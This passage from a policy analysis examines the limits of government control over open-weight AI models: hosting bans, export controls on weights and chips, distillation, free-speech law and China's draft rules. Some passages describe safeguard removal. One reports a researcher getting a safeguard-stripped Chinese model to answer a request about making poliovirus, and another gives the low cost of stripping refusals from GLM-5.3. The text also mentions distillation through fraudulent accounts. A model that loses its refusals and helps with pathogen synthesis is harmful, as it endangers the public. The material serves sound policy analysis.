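Filters and tests work only if developers use them, and many important developers are in other countries. A government can influence its own developers, hosting sites, cloud companies and businesses, and it can make large training runs abroad more expensive. But it cannot recall a copy of a model or stop a determined person from using one.

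### The case that control is futile

Hedlin lists some of the most capable open-weight models of September 2026: GLM-5.3, Kimi K3, DeepSeek V4.1-Flash and Qwen3.8. All four are Chinese, and an American law on releases might not have stopped any of them. MacCarthy quotes the AI reporter Tony Peng, who says that published weights "are shared globally in minutes". Peng concludes that an American ban would stop only law-abiding companies and researchers, while criminals abroad would download the model anyway.

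Copies are also hard to find. In November, the House Homeland Security Committee (2026) and the House's select committee on China reported on their investigation of American companies that use Chinese models. The committees compared these models to network equipment from the Chinese company Huawei, which American carriers kept buying after Congress warned about it in 2012. Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to remove and replace such equipment. Models are harder for inspectors to find than radios on masts, because a company can download a model once, alter it, rename it and build it into a product whose buyers never learn what is inside.

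The victims may live in a third country. The committees cite public reports that an attacker broke into several large South Korean banks and other financial institutions around the end of September, using a Chinese open-source hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. South Korea would have had little power to enforce a law on model releases against DeepSeek, which is based in China.

These arguments are persuasive for copies that already exist, but less so for the first release of a new model, because whoever publishes it lives under some government. They are also weaker for the largest models, which are awkward to download and run. Even at only four bits per parameter, the files for Kimi K3, which has nearly 3 trillion parameters, would total about 1.5 terabytes and take over three hours to download on a gigabit connection. Running the model would take at least 19 chips with 80 gigabytes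 of memory each. Most people would have to rent those chips, which would cost only about $38 an hour at the $2 per chip Clark assumed. That cost would deter few criminals, but a cloud company would have a chance to notice them.

### The developer, before release

A government has the most power over a developer that is in its territory and has not yet published its weights. It can require tests, delay the release or forbid it, and if the developer obeys, there are no public copies to track down.

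Foreign developers are harder to influence. MacCarthy would bar any model, open or closed, from the American market unless it complied with American safety rules. That could matter to Moonshot, which sells access to its models, but it would matter less to a laboratory that gives its weights away and earns nothing in the United States.

Washington could also punish foreign developers. *US holds off blacklisting DeepSeek and 100-plus Chinese firms* (Stan, 2026) reports that a government panel approved adding DeepSeek and the others to the Entity List, but that the administration held off to avoid friction with Beijing. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent has said sanctions are "on the table", according to the legal publication Lawfare.

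Adding a company to the Entity List may achieve little. Z.ai is already on the list, yet it published GLM-5.2 and GLM-5.3, and at least one American company, Hugging Face, used GLM-5.2.

### Hosting sites, cloud companies and business users

MacCarthy argues that safety reviews will be ineffective unless the government bans models that fail them, and that a ban would reduce access even if some copies survived. People usually get weights from a platform such as Hugging Face, or run them on servers from Amazon, Google or Microsoft, and all of these companies are subject to American law. If they stopped carrying a banned model, ordinary businesses would find it as unattractive as stolen credit cards. MacCarthy compares Peng's objection to the slogan that if guns are outlawed, only outlaws will have guns, and replies that gun bans have greatly improved public safety around the world.

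The evidence here consists of analogies, and guns are a poor one because they are much harder to copy than model weights. Child sexual abuse images, another of MacCarthy's examples, are a closer match because they are files, as weights are. Bans have not eliminated these images but do keep mainstream companies from offering them.

A ban would probably work best against people with little skill or patience. MacCarthy describes how Andrew Yoon of the non-profit CivAI told a Chinese model with its safeguards removed that he wanted to start a pandemic, and asked how to make poliovirus. The model answered, though its answer may not have worked. Some people who would ask such a question might give up if the altered model were hard to find, but a foreign intelligence service would not.

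Truth on the Market's *Open Models, Closed Minds* (2026) opposes export controls but favours acting through the firms that provide access to models. Those firms' control is also limited. A platform with more than two million models would have to recognise renamed and altered copies of a banned one. A cloud company knows who is renting many chips but may not know what they are running. Neither can control what happens on a private machine or a foreign host.

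Rules for business users can keep a model out of a government office or a power company, which matters if the model has a hidden backdoor or if its developer later changes the terms. Zhou (2026), in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models—Yet It Is Taking Action*, describes bans on government purchases as part of what Washington is doing instead of a general ban. The House committees found much of the use of Chinese models hard to track, and one group of their recommendations is headed "Know What Is Running". A disclosure requirement would make this use easier to track, but criminals would have no reason to comply.

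### Does restriction drive use out of sight?

*The Open-Weight Paradox* argues that restrictions can make matters worse. People who lose legal access may turn to informal channels, foreign providers and smuggled chips, where nobody can supervise them. The paper offers three pieces of evidence:

- American prosecutors broke up a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of Nvidia chips between October 2024 and May 2025.
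- In a survey of 302 cybersecurity leaders by the research firm Gartner, 69% suspected or had evidence that employees were using public AI tools their organisations had prohibited.
- Hugging Face grew to more than two million public models, while simple programs let people run small ones at home.

This evidence shows that people evade restrictions, but not that restrictions increase harm. The smugglers evaded a control on chips, the employees evaded an office policy, and Hugging Face grew without any ban on its models. None of these cases shows what happens to misuse when a government bans a particular set of weights. A person who runs a model at home is already out of sight, so a ban would not hide them further. The argument is stronger for companies that use hosted models, because a ban on American hosts could send them to foreign hosts that keep no records.

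The paper favours building controls into the hardware. Chips could produce a verifiable record of the work they do and limit large jobs that lack one, and an international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency could oversee the system. Older chips are a problem, as the paper acknowledges. Such a limit would also catch large training runs but could easily miss the removal of a model's refusals. The House committees estimate that stripping safeguards from GLM-5.3 costs a few thousand dollars of computing.

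### Export controls on weights

An export control requires a company to get a licence before sending something abroad. Khawam (2026) argues in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that these controls can still work after developers lose control of their weights, but "only at the right chokepoints".

Khawam starts with closed models, where the government could restrict access through the developer. The June 2026 order kept foreigners from using Anthropic's Mythos and Fable by requiring a licence. Anthropic could not check every user's nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for all its customers worldwide. The order therefore blocked foreign access, but it also led to a shutdown for users it did not cover. A developer cannot switch off a model this way once its weights are published.

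American export rules do not apply to published software and technology. The National Law Review explains that this is why the Biden administration's rule on weights, since rescinded, did not cover open models. Oddly, a developer might have needed a licence to send its weights to one foreign customer, but not to publish them for anyone to download.

The government could try to end this exemption. The online journal Just Security warns that developers would then have to check the identity of everyone who downloads a model, which would end open access but do little to prevent misuse within the United States. An export control on open releases is therefore close to a ban on publication, and it binds only developers subject to American law.

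### Export controls on chips

Controls on chips act earlier, while a foreign developer is still training its model. Chinese companies that could not buy advanced chips had been able to rent them from data centres in other countries. The US Commerce Department tightened the controls on 19 November 2026. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) now requires a licence to export such chips to a data centre that supplies large amounts of computing power to companies based in certain countries. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), these are Macau and the countries under an American arms embargo, including China.

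Data centres that already supply such companies must get a licence within 90 days to continue. The department also requires a licence to ship advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where it sees a high risk of diversion. American-owned companies there are exempt if the sales are reported.

The stated aim of the chip controls is to weaken Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models. A rough calculation suggests that this is hard. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train, or about 2 million chip-hours at the speed Clark assumed for an H100. If smuggled chips cost $40,000 each, the network that prosecutors broke up moved about 4,000 of them, enough to do that much training in three weeks. Companies need many more chips to run experiments and serve paying customers, so the controls still hurt them, and will hurt them more as models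 grow. But the controls apply equally to safe and dangerous models, and have no effect on weights that are already public.

### Action against distillation

Foreign developers can also save compute by training on the outputs of American models. According to the House committees, federal investigations found that major Chinese developers had used proxy networks and fraudulent accounts to collect these outputs in bulk.

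The closed labs have most of the practical means of stopping this. Zhou reports that Anthropic described industrial-scale attempts to do this to Claude in October. The company then stopped users from editing a conversation's history, which makes it harder to extract the model's reasoning. It also strengthened the isolation between its models. The government can help by sharing warnings among labs and penalising companies it can identify.

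These measures can slow a follower, but they cannot remove what a model has already learned. Strict limits on use could also inconvenience honest customers, since a company that sends Claude a million test questions may look like one that is collecting training data. The committees also found that American firms, not only fake accounts, were helping to supply the data that trains Chinese models.

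### Are weights speech?

An American law requiring permission to publish weights would probably face a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects freedom of speech. Courts are especially suspicious of "prior restraints", rules that stop people from speaking until an official approves.

The closest precedents involve encryption. In the 1990s, the US government required a licence to export strong encryption software, and it counted posting the source code online as export. The mathematician Daniel Bernstein sued, and in 1999 a panel of federal appeals judges ruled that his source code was speech and that the licensing scheme was an unlawful prior restraint. The court withdrew that ruling so that more judges could rehear the case, but the government relaxed its rules before they did. In 2000, another appeals court held in *Junger v. Daley* that the First Amendment protects source code.

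The government can sometimes restrict code even when it is protected speech. In *Universal City Studios v. Corley* (2001), a third appeals court upheld an order against posting a program that unlocked DVDs, because the order targeted what the program did rather than what it expressed.

Rozenshtein's *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights* (2024) argues that weights deserve less protection than source code because people use source code to explain ideas to one another, while weights mainly give instructions to a machine. Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* adds that limits on sharing weights would target the dangerous abilities they provide, and that courts have repeatedly upheld such limits even for source code.

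Another Lawfare essay disagrees, arguing that language models have a claim to be "pure speech" because they are models of human expression. If they are pure speech, the government would have to pass strict scrutiny, the most demanding test, by showing that its rule was narrowly designed to serve a compelling purpose.

A court that followed *Corley* might well accept a narrow rule against publishing models that had failed a test for dangerous abilities. A licence requirement based on training compute alone would be easier to challenge, because the government would be restricting publication without evidence that the models were dangerous.

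The free-speech protections that Vagle wants in any licensing system have a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a film censorship case. The Supreme Court held that a censor must decide quickly, go to court promptly to keep a film off the screen, and prove that the law does not protect the film. Similar rules for weights would stop a regulator from blocking a release by delaying its decision, but they could cut testing short. OpenAI's plan similarly lets a release go ahead if the government's testers miss their deadline, so it has the same weakness.

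### Would strict rules hand the open ecosystem to China?

Most universities, start-ups and governments will never be able to build a frontier model, and many cannot afford to depend on closed ones, so they will use whatever good open models exist. Another Just Security essay therefore argues that shutting down American open-weight development would probably not slow China, and would steer the rest of the world towards Chinese models. The Trump administration has long held a similar view. According to Export Compliance Daily's *White House Official* (2025), White House science adviser Michael Kratsios rejected export controls on open models in August 2025 and wanted America to offer the best ones. He added that American companies were leading at the time.

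A year later, most of the leading open models were Chinese, although no federal law restricted American releases, so regulation cannot explain much of the American decline. Strict rules could still widen the gap. That is a good reason not to ban American open models but a weaker reason not to test them, particularly if the same tests applied to Chinese models on the American market.

Congress is already considering the bill The Star reported on, which would promote American open models. Hedlin wants the government to go further and promise a set payment for any American open model that meets published standards for performance and safety. The government would pay only on delivery and take no stake in the company. Hedlin thinks the programme would need tens of billions of dollars. Government agencies that need to adapt and host their own models would also favour secure American open ones,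 and closed labs could sell American open-weight developers the right to distil the labs' models.

Paying for safety affects only developers who want the money. A rich company could ignore the offer and publish a dangerous model unless a rule stopped it. A safer American model would give ordinary users a better choice, but the less safe Chinese model would remain available, and criminals would still prefer it. Hedlin expects open models to need safety rules of their own, so the plan would not replace regulation.

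### China's rules on release

The Chinese government also worries about open weights. According to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026), officials met Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai to discuss new export limits and tougher penalties for the theft of AI technology.

On 16 October China's commerce ministry (MOFCOM) and science ministry published a draft that would add 23 AI technologies to the country's export control list. The official announcement, MOFCOM's *商务部 科技部公告2026年第48号* (2026), invited comments until 15 November. In the meantime, companies must register before they transfer listed technology abroad or license it for use there. Technology that is already public, for example through an open-source release, is exempt.

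Xie and Huang (2026), in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*, report the commerce ministry's explanation of how the draft would treat a model on the restricted list:

| How a Chinese company offers the model abroad | Treatment under the draft |
|---|---|
| Through an API, website or app, or as a small version on the user's device | Outside the rules |
| By publishing it as open source | Automatic licence |
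| By installing it on the company's own cloud servers abroad | Inside the rules, but may get an automatic licence |
| By installing it on other servers abroad | Inside the rules |

Companies would get an automatic licence almost as soon as they reported the export. An account affiliated with state media said on 22 October that DeepSeek and MiniMax had completed registration for open release and overseas licensing, according to ChinaTechNews' *China won’t stop its AI from going global* (2026).

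The draft is stricter about some abilities. It would ban the export of technology that uses AI to generate and mutate malicious code, and restrict technology that uses AI to help find software flaws. Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026) reports that it would also ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data. GLM-5.3 can find flaws and write code to exploit them, so the draft could cover it if officials apply these categories to general-purpose models.

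As drafted, the rules would probably stop few open releases. But companies would have to notify the Chinese government before publishing, which would give it a chance to object while the weights were still private. If officials stopped granting licences automatically, they could reduce the world's supply of strong open models more than any American ban could.

### Prospects for an agreement on testing

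During Xi Jinping's state visit to the United States in September, the U.S. and China agreed to set up a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and a channel for communicating about AI incidents. Xinhua's *Urgent* (2026) reported that the next round of talks would be in November. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes nearly identical statements from the White House and the Chinese State Council, neither of which mentions testing models before release. An incident channel could help one country warn the other about a dangerous open model, but probably only after people had downloaded it.

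MacCarthy thinks cooperation can last if the common interest is "clear, narrow, and technical", and points out that the two countries' police already work together against child pornography networks and online scam centres. Requiring Chinese models to pass American tests before entering the American market would give Washington something to bargain with. Hedlin thinks an agreement would be easier if both countries had frontier open models, because their commitments would then be comparable. Otherwise, Beijing might see an American proposal as a pretext for holding back China's AI industry. The new chip rule, which openly aims to weaken Chinese companies' ability to train advanced models, will make that suspicion harder to dispel.

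Open weights would make one part of an agreement easy to verify. Each government could test its own developers' models for a shared list of dangerous abilities before release. Once a model was public, the other government could download it and repeat the tests. Cheating would be discovered too late to stop that release, but the discovery would put later cooperation at risk. Biological weapons look like the most promising place to start, because neither government could count on an epidemic staying in the other's country.
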